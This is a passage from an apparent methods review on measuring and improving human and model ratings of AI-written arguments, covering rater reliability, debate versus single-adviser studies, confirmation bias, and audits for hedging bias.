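Eight raters give 0.798, so it takes nine to pass 0.80, a common target. The number rises quickly when single raters agree less:

| Correlation between two raters | Reliability with 5 raters | Reliability with 10 raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
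|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |

A reliability of 0.80 means the averages from two such panels, recruited the same way, should correlate at 0.80.

The formula assumes that any two raters agree about as well as any other two, that all raters use a similar spread of scores, and that they work independently, without talking or seeing each other's scores. It holds only for texts that vary in quality about as much as the ones used to estimate *r*. A study of AI-written arguments of nearly equal quality will need more raters than a study that mixes excellent and terrible ones. The 0.33 comes from people who had rated a lot of rationales, so occasional raters may agree less.

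The rationales in that study had about 11 ratings each, which gives a reliability of about 0.85 if these assumptions hold. Random error therefore can't be the main reason the ratings predicted accuracy so poorly.

### Noise, or differences in what readers value

Low agreement can come from carelessness or from real differences in what readers value. Researchers should address carelessness by training the raters, removing the worst ones or recruiting more, but removing people who disagree because of their values just makes the panel more uniform. Robinson and colleagues attribute the disagreement in their results to the subjective nature of persuasiveness rather than to "annotation noise", though they acknowledge in their limitations that differences in attention may have added noise.

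Each rater made only three comparisons, so there is no way to tell whether a rater who disagreed with the others would have made the same choice again. Political differences probably explain little of the disagreement, because the debaters in each comparison argued from the same side and left-leaning and right-leaning raters produced similar rankings. The remaining possible explanations are differences in taste, differences in how people read the excerpts, and inattention.

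Elaraby and colleagues provide some evidence that careless or confused raters can cause a lot of disagreement. They asked raters whether a rationale pointed out weaknesses in the rejected argument and whether it added anything new. Workers with good approval records who had not taken the team's qualification test reached an alpha of 0.17 on the first question and 0.18 on the second. Workers who had passed it reached 0.82 and 0.31.

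Most of the disagreement about weaknesses was avoidable. Agreement on novelty remained difficult, perhaps because people differ about what counts as a new point. But the test also selected workers who gave the answers the team expected, so some of the improvement may come from choosing people who already read the question as the team did.

#### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings by the same person would separate noise from stable differences. Suppose raters score the same arguments again a month later, in a new order. In both of these invented studies, the correlation between two different people is 0.33:

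| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two people | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation between one person's first and second scores | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Variance from stable personal differences | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Variance from noise | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The correlation between two raters' scores is the share of the variance that is common to all raters. The correlation between one rater's scores from two sessions includes that share plus the rater's own stable preferences, so subtracting the between-rater correlation from it leaves the personal part. In study A, raters' two sets of scores barely correlate, and most of the disagreement between raters is noise. In study B, raters are consistent but apply different standards. Raters who remember their earlier scores will look more consistent than they are, so the gap between sessions should be long enough for them to forget.

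Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models. Gemma, the model that produced their main scores, rated each message three times. For respect for groups, the ICC was 0.756 among Gemma's three ratings but only 0.294 between Gemma's combined scores and Gemini's. Random variation in Gemma's scores therefore can't explain most of the disagreement between the two models. This example illustrates the method, but the result may differ for human raters, who may be less consistent with themselves.

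Even a stable difference between raters may not reflect different values. Two raters who read "likely" differently, as people did in the IPCC study, could disagree about an argument each time they rated it, even if they wanted the same things from it. Cooper and colleagues found that their hardest disagreements came mainly from how raters interpreted the texts, and much less often from their views on the underlying philosophical question. Some arose because raters misjudged by eye what share of a critique's statements were correct.

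An unclear rubric can have the same effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a person's ratings of persuasive conversations with a model's. Weighted kappa was 0.94 for calls to action and 0.58 for appeals to morals and values, but agreement was poor on a feature called "hedging and tradeoffs". The researchers found that the model had focused on the trade-offs. An argument can discuss trade-offs without using words like "may", so two careful raters could consistently score this feature differently. Scoring hedging and trade-offs separately would probably improve agreement more than adding raters.

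Raters may score an argument differently because they hold different values or because they interpret it differently. To tell which, researchers can ask raters to record how they read each hedge and the most important reason for their score. If two raters describe the argument in the same way but one cares more about jobs and the other about buses, they disagree because of their values. Researchers can also check whether raters with similar opinions on the topic agree with one another more than with everyone else.

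Recruiting more raters makes the average more stable whether they disagree because of noise or personal standards, since the Spearman–Brown formula counts both in 1 − *r*. But a stable average may not match anyone's opinion. If half the population would give a blunt, confident argument 80 and the other half would give it 20, a large panel will reliably give it about 50. A developer training a model on these scores would learn more from knowing that there are two groups, so researchers should keep individual ratings and publish them along with the average.

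### Perfect agreement on a shared mistake

Suppose three raters score four arguments for how well the reasons support the conclusion. They judge the reasons perfectly, but each of them takes 20 points off any argument that contains hedges:

| Argument | Wording | Deserved score | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hedged | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | Plain | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
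| C | Hedged | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | Plain | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Percent agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha and the ICC are all 1. Yet B ranks above A and D ranks above C, and both rankings are wrong.

If the researcher then trains the raters to ignore hedges, and the training works for the first two raters but not the third, the averages for A and C rise to 73 and 43, which puts all four arguments in the right order. But the raters now agree fully only on B and D, and every coefficient falls. A researcher who looked only at reliability would conclude that the training had made the ratings worse.

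## Resolving disagreements and helping raters judge

When two raters score the same argument 0.2 and 0.7, researchers can average the scores, have the raters discuss them, or ask each rater to reconsider. They can also help raters before they score, by showing them an opposing argument or giving them time to look things up. Any of these methods may make the scores more accurate, but some may only bring them closer together.

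### Discussing 52 critiques

Cooper and colleagues tested discussion on a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions from their dataset. Four raters scored every critique, a fifth scored the first 43, and a sixth scored the first 23, all without seeing one another's scores. The raters then discussed their differences and revised their scores in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, with some further discussion in writing. They could change a score only if they had a reason other than the fact that others disagreed.

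To measure the effect, the team averaged the final weighted rubric scores (described earlier) for each critique and calculated how far each rater was from that average. A rater who always matched the average would have a distance of 0, and one who was always off by a tenth of the scale would have a distance of 0.1.

The raters' distances from the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. In nearly all cases of large disagreement, the gap shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

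These distances understate how far each rater is from the others, because the group average includes the rater's own score. Suppose three raters give a critique 0.2 and a fourth gives it 0.6. The average is 0.3, so the fourth rater is 0.3 from the average but 0.4 from the other three raters. With four raters, the distance from the group average is always a quarter smaller than the distance from the average of the other three.

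GPT-5's distance from the same final averages was 0.169, with no such discount applied. Removing the discount for the raters could raise their highest starting distance from 0.127 to as much as 0.169. Their final distances would rise to 0.092 at most, so the raters did move closer together, but the difference between the least typical rater's starting distance and GPT-5's distance may be much smaller than it looks.

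Discussion would also reduce the distances between scores if one confident person talked the others into a misreading, and the final average would shift with them. The rule about needing a reason makes this less likely, but a wrong reason can be persuasive too. To test for this, a researcher could have two groups discuss the same critiques separately. If discussion removes errors, the two groups' averages should be closer after the meetings than before.

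### Looking again alone

Emery Cooper also rechecked most of her scores before she saw anyone else's. This reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the distance the raters reached after the meetings.

She could check against the verdicts of the best model judges, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again. She had first scored many of these critiques under earlier versions of the rubric, so the improvement may also come partly from bringing old scores into line with new rules. This is also one person's result on 52 critiques, and her own final scores are part of the average.

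Still, rechecking takes little time. If only the four main raters attended the meetings, the discussion took about 30 hours of their combined time, or 35 minutes per critique. Rechecking a short critique should take no longer than the original 5 to 15 minutes. A study of policy arguments could sensibly have raters score everything twice, some days apart, and then discuss only the arguments on which their scores still differ widely. When a rater revises a score, Cooper and colleagues keep the original and the rater notes the reason, so other researchers can see how much the discussion changed the scores.

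The test also gives a rough limit on how well anyone could predict the experts' scores. Epoch AI reports that the team estimates the best achievable correlation at around 0.85, based on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. If a perfect judge would reach only 0.85, about 72% of the variation in the experts' scores (0.85²) reflects the quality of the critiques, and the rest is error. A model that scored well above 0.85 would probably have learned the raters' habits as well as their standards.

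### Why careful raters disagree

Apart from different readings of the text, large disagreements most often arose because raters had different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Raters also sometimes disagreed about whether a line of argument was right. Disagreements about the share of correct statements were usually easy to settle.

A position can be hard to interpret even when its author is one of the raters. One position in the dataset is a blog post by the rater Caspar Oesterheld, and there was debate over whether it had one main conclusion or several. The answer determines how central a critique of the post's opening assumption is.

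Three disagreements in the test remained large. In one, a text could be read in two ways, and each side found the other's reading implausible.

Raters also disagreed about a critique that appeals to intuition. The position it criticizes is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic asks the reader to imagine a person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth. The critic argues that it seems odd to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree. Three raters gave this critique overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35.

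More discussion probably won't settle a disagreement like that. If a rater doesn't find it odd, there is little else in the critique that could persuade her. A researcher could ask a sample of people about the two cases, which would at least show how common the intuition is. Otherwise it's better to report both scores than to press for agreement.

#### The housing quotas

The last disagreement was about the proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions. The argument for it is that where people live controls their access to schools, transport and credit, and that discrimination has confined many minority families to poor districts. If housing quotas failed, the proposal would have the state relocate households and pay them fair compensation. The critic replies that planners shouldn't override people's right to choose where they live, even for equality.

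All four raters gave the critique a centrality of 1. Their other main scores were:

| Rater | Strength | Correctness | Overall | Distance from the four raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Oesterheld | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Kastner | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nguyen | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

(The distances are calculated here from the printed scores.) The average overall score is 0.42, which is close to Cooper's and Nguyen's scores but far from the other two.

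Part of the disagreement was over whether the position already allowed for the objection (had "priced it in", in Cooper and colleagues' words).

The text of the position supports either answer. The offer of compensation suggests the author knows people lose something by relocating and thinks the benefits are worth it. On that reading, the critic has only restated a known loss, and a score near 0.13 makes sense. But paying for a loss is different from having the right to impose it, and the position contains nothing about rights. A rater who thinks the author overlooked them could reasonably give 0.70.

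Adding the sentence "This limits people's choice of where to live, but the gains in equality matter more" to the position would remove most of the ambiguity. The position would then clearly account for the objection, and the critic would have to explain why the right outweighs the gains. Cooper and colleagues similarly conclude that critiques are easier to rate when the position contains more background.

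Suppose a model argues that a city should raise its payroll tax to pay for buses, and a critic replies that taxes eliminate jobs. Everyone who proposes a tax has heard this objection. A researcher can tell raters in advance which common objections to treat as known, and ask them to credit the critic only for evidence about how many jobs this tax would eliminate.

### Two AI debaters or one adviser

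Few experts can meet for eight hours, so an AI system that helped a single rater judge better would be useful. Most experiments on this come from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems that draw on knowledge those people lack.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with a single adviser. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and showed them factual claims about the disease. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers, so each had a known answer.

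Participants first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and participants could question either copy. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The copies had source documents to cite in both kinds of session. Participants then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

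| Participants | Debate, before | Debate, after | One adviser, before | One adviser, after | Lead of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The lead among sceptical participants was not statistically significant. Debate helped both groups by about seven points, so the gap in the last column comes mainly from the single adviser, which misled mainstream participants more than sceptical ones.

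Debate helped mainly by keeping participants from abandoning correct answers. Among mainstream participants, 8.6% of debate sessions ended with someone giving up a correct answer for a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. People who started out wrong corrected themselves about equally often in both formats. In a rating study, debate may therefore do more to prevent AI-written arguments from misleading good raters than to improve poor raters.

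The comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser is wrong. From the detailed results Rahman and colleagues print, participants ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer, and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, one adviser matches debate when

84*p* + 37(1 − *p*) = 70,

so *p* is about 0.70. If people reacted to it in the same way, an adviser that was right more often than that would beat the debate.

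The results on climate claims partly test this. Here, the single adviser chose its own side and was right 92.5% of the time. Debate's lead shrank to 3.8 points, as the calculation would suggest, but didn't disappear. The claims were different, so the 70% figure doesn't carry over exactly. Debate's lead was also over people who talked to the adviser, not over the adviser itself, and anyone who always accepted the adviser's answer would have matched its accuracy.

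Some of the benefit should carry over to policy arguments, because they contain factual and causal claims too. If a model writes that firms left after the last tax increase, a second model can point out that a recession began in the same year. A rater who reads both is more likely to notice that the recession could explain why the firms left. It's much less clear that debate would help with a claim such as "jobs matter more than buses", which has no right answer.

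The two debaters were also copies of the same model, so neither could win just by being the better writer. This safeguard is lost if a strong model writes the tax argument and a weak one criticises it. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false, so a rater might side with the more skilful debater whether or not its reasons were better.

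Reading a debate also changes what a rater's score measures. She may lower the tax argument's score because of an objection she would never have thought of. That's desirable when scoring argument quality, but it would spoil a study of persuasiveness, since ordinary readers won't see the objection.

### Research that makes people surer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that people can appear to judge AI answers well without judging them at all. They reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. The 2022 result looked like evidence that people can find a model's mistakes by questioning it.

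On the general-knowledge questions, however, participants did worse when they sent more messages. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

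A person and a model together can get more answers right than either would alone, even if the person never checks the model's reasoning. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions. A person knows the answers to 30 and guesses the rest, so she gets about 65 right alone. The model gets 70 right and is equally likely to be right on each question. If she answers her 30 herself and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, this gain disappears, and she will miss the errors that remain.

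For policy arguments, this strategy means trusting one's own opinion. A rater who is sure that payroll taxes drive firms away will score the tax argument by whether it agrees with her. A rater with no opinion may accept the model's claims. A researcher can see when this goes wrong if the correct answers are known, but otherwise the rater's scores may look sensible.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and experts had verified the right one. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also got a list of questions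 written by the same model to guide their research.

The guidance did not help. Participants who had it got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it, and accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have given 75%. Experts who reviewed the guidance for questions the model had got wrong judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer. Newer models might well write better guidance, so this result is weak evidence about guidance in general.

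Probably more important, participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value, but it still moved them in the wrong direction. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and so concluded that it must be right.

When a rater searches for a claim and finds nothing against it, that supports the claim only if the search would have turned up a contradiction had the claim been false. Say a rater has read that a payroll tax will make firms leave. She searches for "firms leaving because of payroll tax" and finds three news stories about firms that left. She would have found such stories even if most firms stayed, since news outlets rarely report on firms that stay. She would do better to look up the number of firms in cities that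 raised the tax and in similar cities that didn't.

This effect seems likely to carry over to policy arguments, and could be worse there because evidence for both sides is easy to find. It casts some doubt on the common assumption that raters do better with more research time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, calls for experiments on whether extra time helps or hurts people whose first belief is wrong.

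For now, the order of tasks is the easiest thing to change. Raters can score an argument before they see any verdict from a model, as Cooper did. Before searching, they can also write down what they would expect to find if the argument were wrong. There is little direct evidence for either precaution. In a smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chatted with an older model about similar questions, and half also read arguments for both answers. Those who read both sides got 73% right and the others 69%, but the model alone got 75%.

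### Splitting an argument among judges

A long argument can be too much for one rater to check. In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument correctly if each saw only one step of it.

For each argument, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender. The expert supported this claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations. Another expert picked quotations to rebut the smaller claims. One judge might see a smaller claim with its quotations, while another might see the main claim and have to assume that the smaller ones were true. Each judge then gave a probability that the claim they saw was true.

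Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed. This method was right on 69% of the 49 claims. Judges who saw only the main claim and its quotations were right 65% of the time, and judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time.

These figures are too favourable because Ought chose the rules for combining the probabilities after seeing the results. For example, it could use the median judge's probability for each step or that of one of the most sceptical judges, and it could set the pass mark high or low. Ought reports that two other settings for the full method gave 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about single steps, so the outcome depended heavily on which judges' estimates were used. The experiment doesn't show that splitting an argument into more steps is better than showing judges the quotations.

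Requiring every step to pass causes trouble as arguments get longer. If judges correctly accept a sound step 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a sound argument with four steps passes only

0.9⁴ = 66%

of the time. A more lenient pass mark would let more bad arguments through.

Judges accepted some false claims because they didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad the film had spread. But he admired the film for its artistry, and none of the evidence showed that he was glad about the message. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and missing evidence can't be quoted. Ought found this kind of oversight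 in eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under one setting.

The payroll tax argument is easy to split between judges. One could estimate how likely firms are to leave, given that rents are lower next door. Another could estimate whether revenue would fall if they left. A judge who sees only the step about rents may not realise that it is part of a case against a tax, so her politics should have less influence on her answer. Ought didn't test this, because few people have strong feelings about an old film review.

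The film reviews were also easier to check, because experts could find out whether a claim was true by reading one page, whereas no single document settles whether the last tax increase caused the fall in employment. Judges who see only one step of an argument also can't notice that it contradicts another, and people overlook contradictions even when they have the whole argument in front of them. Splitting policy arguments therefore seems useful for checking individual claims, but someone still has to read the whole text before scoring it.

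### Planting flaws in policy arguments

All these experiments on helping raters relied on known answers. Researchers can approximate this for policy arguments by planting a flaw, such as a missing step or a contradiction, and checking whether raters find it. Park and colleagues did this with explanations of moral verdicts. A researcher could repeat the test on tax arguments and give half the raters an AI critic.

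The set should also include arguments without a planted flaw. An AI critic usually finds something to criticize, so raters who believe every criticism would catch all the planted flaws but also mark down sound arguments. If raters with the critic catch 70% of the flaws instead of 40%, but also report flaws in 50% of the sound arguments instead of 20%, the critic has only made them more suspicious.

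This works for facts and logic, but whether jobs matter more than buses is a value judgment, so the researcher can't plant a wrong answer to it. The researcher can check whether help brings the scores of the tax's supporters and opponents closer together, but that could happen because the critic has pushed both groups towards the side its comments favour.

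## Testing finished scores for wording bias

A researcher can plant hedges and boosters in an argument as easily as flaws, then see whether the scores change. An audit of a finished set of scores could go like this:

1. Draw a random sample of arguments from the set, making sure it includes both high and low scores.
2. Write a plain, a hedged and a boosted version of each one.
3. Have people who won't do any rating check that the versions give the same reasons.
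4. Recruit new raters from the same pool and give them the original rubric. Assign the versions at random, so that each rater sees only one version of any argument.
5. Subtract the average plain score from the average hedged score and from the average boosted score, and report both differences with their margins of error.

It helps to have another group rate the original texts. If their averages are far from the finished scores, the new raters differ from the old ones, and the audit may not apply to those scores.

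### Keeping the reasons the same

Editing by hand is safest for short arguments. Language models can rewrite hundreds of arguments quickly, but they tend to change more than the researcher asked for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats a rewrite that changes exactly one thing as an unattainable ideal, and model rewrites as approximations of it. When Chen and colleagues had models add emotion to fallacious arguments, the original fallacy survived in only 89% of them.

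Suppose a model adds "undoubtedly" to the tax argument and also corrects a typo. If the score rises, the researcher can't tell which change caused it. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem in tests of reward models, which developers train to predict human choices. It has the model rewrite the text twice, first to add "undoubtedly" and then to remove it. The typo is gone from both rewrites, so it can't explain a difference between their scores.

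If the original averages 3.4, the boosted version 3.7, and the twice-rewritten plain version 3.6, the boosters added about 0.1 points and the model's other changes added 0.2. Without the second rewrite, the researcher would have attributed all 0.3 points to the boosters.

Someone still has to read the versions to check that they give the same reasons. One checker can list the reasons in each version without seeing the others, and a second can compare the lists. The earlier hedged tax argument would fail this check because "some firms" makes a narrower claim, while "I think firms will leave" would pass.

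### How many ratings an audit needs

The standard formula for the number of ratings per version is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 1 point and a difference of 0.2 points,

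*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 1 / 0.04 = 392.

Three versions therefore need 1,176 ratings. Testing both the hedged and the boosted version against the plain one makes a false positive more likely than a single test would. Halving the significance level for each test corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 475 ratings per version.

The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, as they would be if every rater scored one argument. In practice, people score several, and a lenient person is lenient each time. If each rater scores *m* arguments, all in the same version, and two scores by the same person have a correlation of *r*, the researcher has to multiply the number of ratings by

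1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

For five arguments per rater and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1.8:

| Difference to detect | Independent ratings per version | Ratings per version, five per rater | Raters per version, five ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 63 | 113 | 23 |
| 0.3 points | 175 | 314 | 63 |
| 0.2 points | 392 | 706 | 142 |
| 0.1 points | 1,568 | 2,823 | 565 |

Each rater could instead see some arguments plain, others hedged and others boosted. Her leniency then affects all versions about equally, so the audit needs fewer ratings. But she may notice the contrast between styles. In the puzzle experiment, hedges on some moves seemed to change how people judged the unhedged moves. If the finished scores came from raters who saw a mixture of styles, the mixed design is closer to those conditions and probably the better choice.

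More raters can't make up for too few arguments, because a booster may raise one argument's score and lower another's. If its effect varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an audit of 10 arguments leaves the average effect uncertain by about 0.19 points either way, even with unlimited raters. With 40 arguments, the uncertainty falls to about 0.09 points.

An audit that finds no significant difference doesn't rule out bias. With 392 independent ratings per version, the margin of error is about 0.14 points. An observed difference of 0.05 would be compatible with a true effect between −0.09 and 0.19.

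The researcher could also test whether boosters help weak arguments more than strong ones, which is likely if confident wording makes raters overlook missing steps. She could delete a necessary step from half of the arguments and compare the effect of boosters in the two halves. Detecting a 0.2-point difference between the effects requires 784 independent ratings in each of four groups, four times the total needed to compare two versions.

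### When a difference is a bias

Whether a score difference between hedged and unhedged wordings is a bias depends on what raters were asked. If they judged how plausible the conclusion is, a higher score for a hedged conclusion is a correct response to a weaker claim. If every group judged how well the reasons support the same named claim, a difference is a bias, provided the reasons are unchanged. If the score measures how much raters changed their minds, a difference isn't an error.

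It's harder to decide whether a score is biased when the rater treats a hedge as information. A rater who reads "I think firms will leave" may think firms are less likely to leave than one who reads "firms will leave", because the writer sounds unsure. In the audit this is a mistake, since the researcher added the hedge at random and it is unrelated to whether firms will leave. But the rater couldn't have known that, and her reaction might be sensible with the original texts.

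The researcher can find out whether raters are right to trust hedged claims less by checking a sample of factual claims from the original texts. If 80% of the unhedged claims are true and only 60% of the hedged ones are, a drop in trust of about 20 percentage points is reasonable. If the model hedges out of habit and 75% of both kinds are true, the same drop is a bias. The AI in the puzzle experiment was close to the second case, because its hedges were a poor guide to its errors.

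### Why existing texts are weaker evidence

Testing whether hedged texts in the finished set have lower scores would take less work than rewriting texts, but hedged and unhedged texts usually differ in other ways too. Quensel and colleagues' result for ChangeMyView changed direction once they divided the number of hedges by the length of the comment. Researchers can control for length, but not for everything that made a writer hedge.

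In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations in which a chatbot argued about the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants. Each extra point on a five-point scale for "hedging and tradeoffs" was associated with 0.117 points less attitude change, also on a five-point scale. Hedging could make a chatbot less persuasive, or chatbots could hedge more when a participant keeps objecting.

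Urging people to act, another feature the researchers rated, is the clearest example of the second kind of explanation. It had the strongest positive association with attitude change (0.379 points). In one conversation they print, the chatbot tells the participant to contact their representatives just after saying it is glad they are "on the same page". The participant had apparently already agreed, so the call to action can't have caused that agreement.

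Comparing only conversations with the same model and prompt doesn't solve this problem, because stubborn and receptive participants still have different conversations. In that comparison, the association for hedging grew to 0.191 points. Comparing whole models can suggest the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 scored highest for hedging under both prompts, yet with the simpler prompt it had the largest average effect of any combination of model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the other prompt was just behind. The researchers describe all these results as associations and suggest assigning the strategies at random. Rewriting makes this possible for wording, since the researcher decides which readers get the hedge.

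### Ways of measuring hedging

In an audit, the researcher inserts the hedges herself, so she knows where they are. To find out how much the finished scores are affected, she has to measure hedging in the scored texts. A bias of 0.2 points in favour of boosters (words that express certainty, such as "clearly") hardly matters if only a few texts contain them.

Quensel and colleagues counted hedges with one long word list. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, split theirs into four bands. They gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas and questioned each model about the argument it had made. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then scored the answers, and people settled disagreements over whether an answer had failed. One of the scores was for grounds, meaning whether the claims gave enough reason for the conclusion.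 The table compares answers with low scores for grounds with all the others:

| Band | Examples | Low score for grounds | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic modals | "might", "perhaps", "seems" | 1.34% of words | 0.88% of words |
| First-person doubt | "I think", "unclear" | In 27.1% of answers | In 18.7% of answers |
| Contrastive connectives | "however", "although" | 0.24% of words | 0.22% of words |
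| Frequency and scope | "often", "in some cases" | 0.21% of words | 0.21% of words |

Answers with low scores for grounds had a median length of 738 words, and those with the highest scores had a median of 767, so length probably doesn't explain the difference in their use of modals.

The bands are useful because they don't all show the same pattern. Words such as "however" were slightly more common in answers with weak grounds, but they were also more common in defences that the judges scored higher for sufficiency, meaning whether the defence as a whole had dealt with the questions. A single count would have mixed the two patterns. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that "however" can introduce either a retreat or a reply to a counterargument.

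The lists also omit "probably" and "likely", two of the most common hedges in English. Of the six hedges in the hedged tax argument, they would catch "may", "could", "might" and "I think" but miss "probably" and "some". They also count "may" when it means permission and "could" when it means ability, as Henselmans and colleagues point out. That might happen often in answers to moral dilemmas, because they discuss what people may or could do.

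Their results also have the usual weakness of existing texts, because wording varied with the model that wrote the defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote roughly half of the defences that failed on sufficiency. First-person doubt appeared in 34.4% of those failures and 17.5% of the other defences, close to the rates for Claude's defences (34.8%) and the other models' (17.4%). The association between first-person doubt and failure may therefore largely reflect how Claude writes. The association for modals is harder to explain by Claude's style, because modal use differed more between good and bad defences than between Claude and the other models.

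No word list can separate a justified hedge from an evasive one. Henselmans and colleagues also searched for phrases that concede a point, such as "you're right", but 96.7% of the defences contained none.

A person or a model can judge hedging in context on a five-point scale. This avoids the problem with "may", but the scale has to be about one thing. In the political persuasion study, a text could score high on "hedging and tradeoffs" either for admitting uncertainty or for presenting real trade-offs. A research assistant checked GPT-5.2's ratings of 100 conversations. For this scale the weighted kappa was 0.215, the lowest of the ten features, and the correlation was 0.114. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.032 for that correlation, but with 100 conversations it would normally be about 0.26.)

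The researchers looked into the disagreement and found that the human had given more weight to words expressing uncertainty, while GPT-5.2 had concentrated on trade-offs. Take these two sentences:

> I think firms will probably leave.

> The tax will cost jobs, but it will pay for the buses.

The human would presumably have scored the first higher for hedging, and the model would have scored the second higher. Both readings fit the instructions fairly well. The association with attitude change is based on GPT-5.2's ratings, so it probably reflects discussion of trade-offs more than the use of words like "may".

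The same study had a five-point scale for confident, assertive language, which the researchers dropped because the ratings didn't vary between models or prompts. The chatbots may all have sounded equally confident, or five points may have been too few to show the differences.

For AI-written arguments, it seems best to count the four bands separately, with "probably" and "likely" added, and to check about a hundred matches by hand. It also seems best to use a separate scale for trade-offs and opposing views.

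### Model judges as a check on human scores

A model judge can be used to check human scores only if it has neither the raters' bias nor a different one of its own. It can score every version of every argument in an afternoon, and scoring the plain version first doesn't affect how it scores the boosted one.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 model judges with people on 631 debate speeches, most around 600 words long. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches. Automated systems produced the rest, some by combining human-written arguments and others with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

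Some of the models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The stronger models also ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores, especially to machine-made speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4, close to the human raters' average. It gave the GPT-2 speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average.

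A researcher who used Qwen to check the human scores would find that it rated GPT-2 almost two points lower than people did. People may have overrated GPT-2, which could be fluent without making much sense, or Qwen may have been too harsh. The disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. The choice of coefficient also affects which model appears to agree more with human raters. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa with them than Llama-3.1-70B, but a lower rank correlation with the average human scores.

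Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five model judges they tested preferred these to the experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so we don't know whether they would have agreed. The experts' speeches were transcribed from recordings, while GPT-4.1's had tidy paragraphs and a clear structure, which model judges may favour. A judge that agrees with people on older texts may therefore be wrong about text from newer models.

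Model judges can also have the bias the audit tests for. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked text down for words that express how sure the writer is, especially words that express uncertainty. Newer judges may do better. But if a judge and a human panel both mark down hedged claims, they will agree on scores that are too low.

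By contrast, Nahar and colleagues found in their experiment that author labels swayed people but, as far as they could tell, not the model judges. A researcher who tested only the models would have missed the effect.

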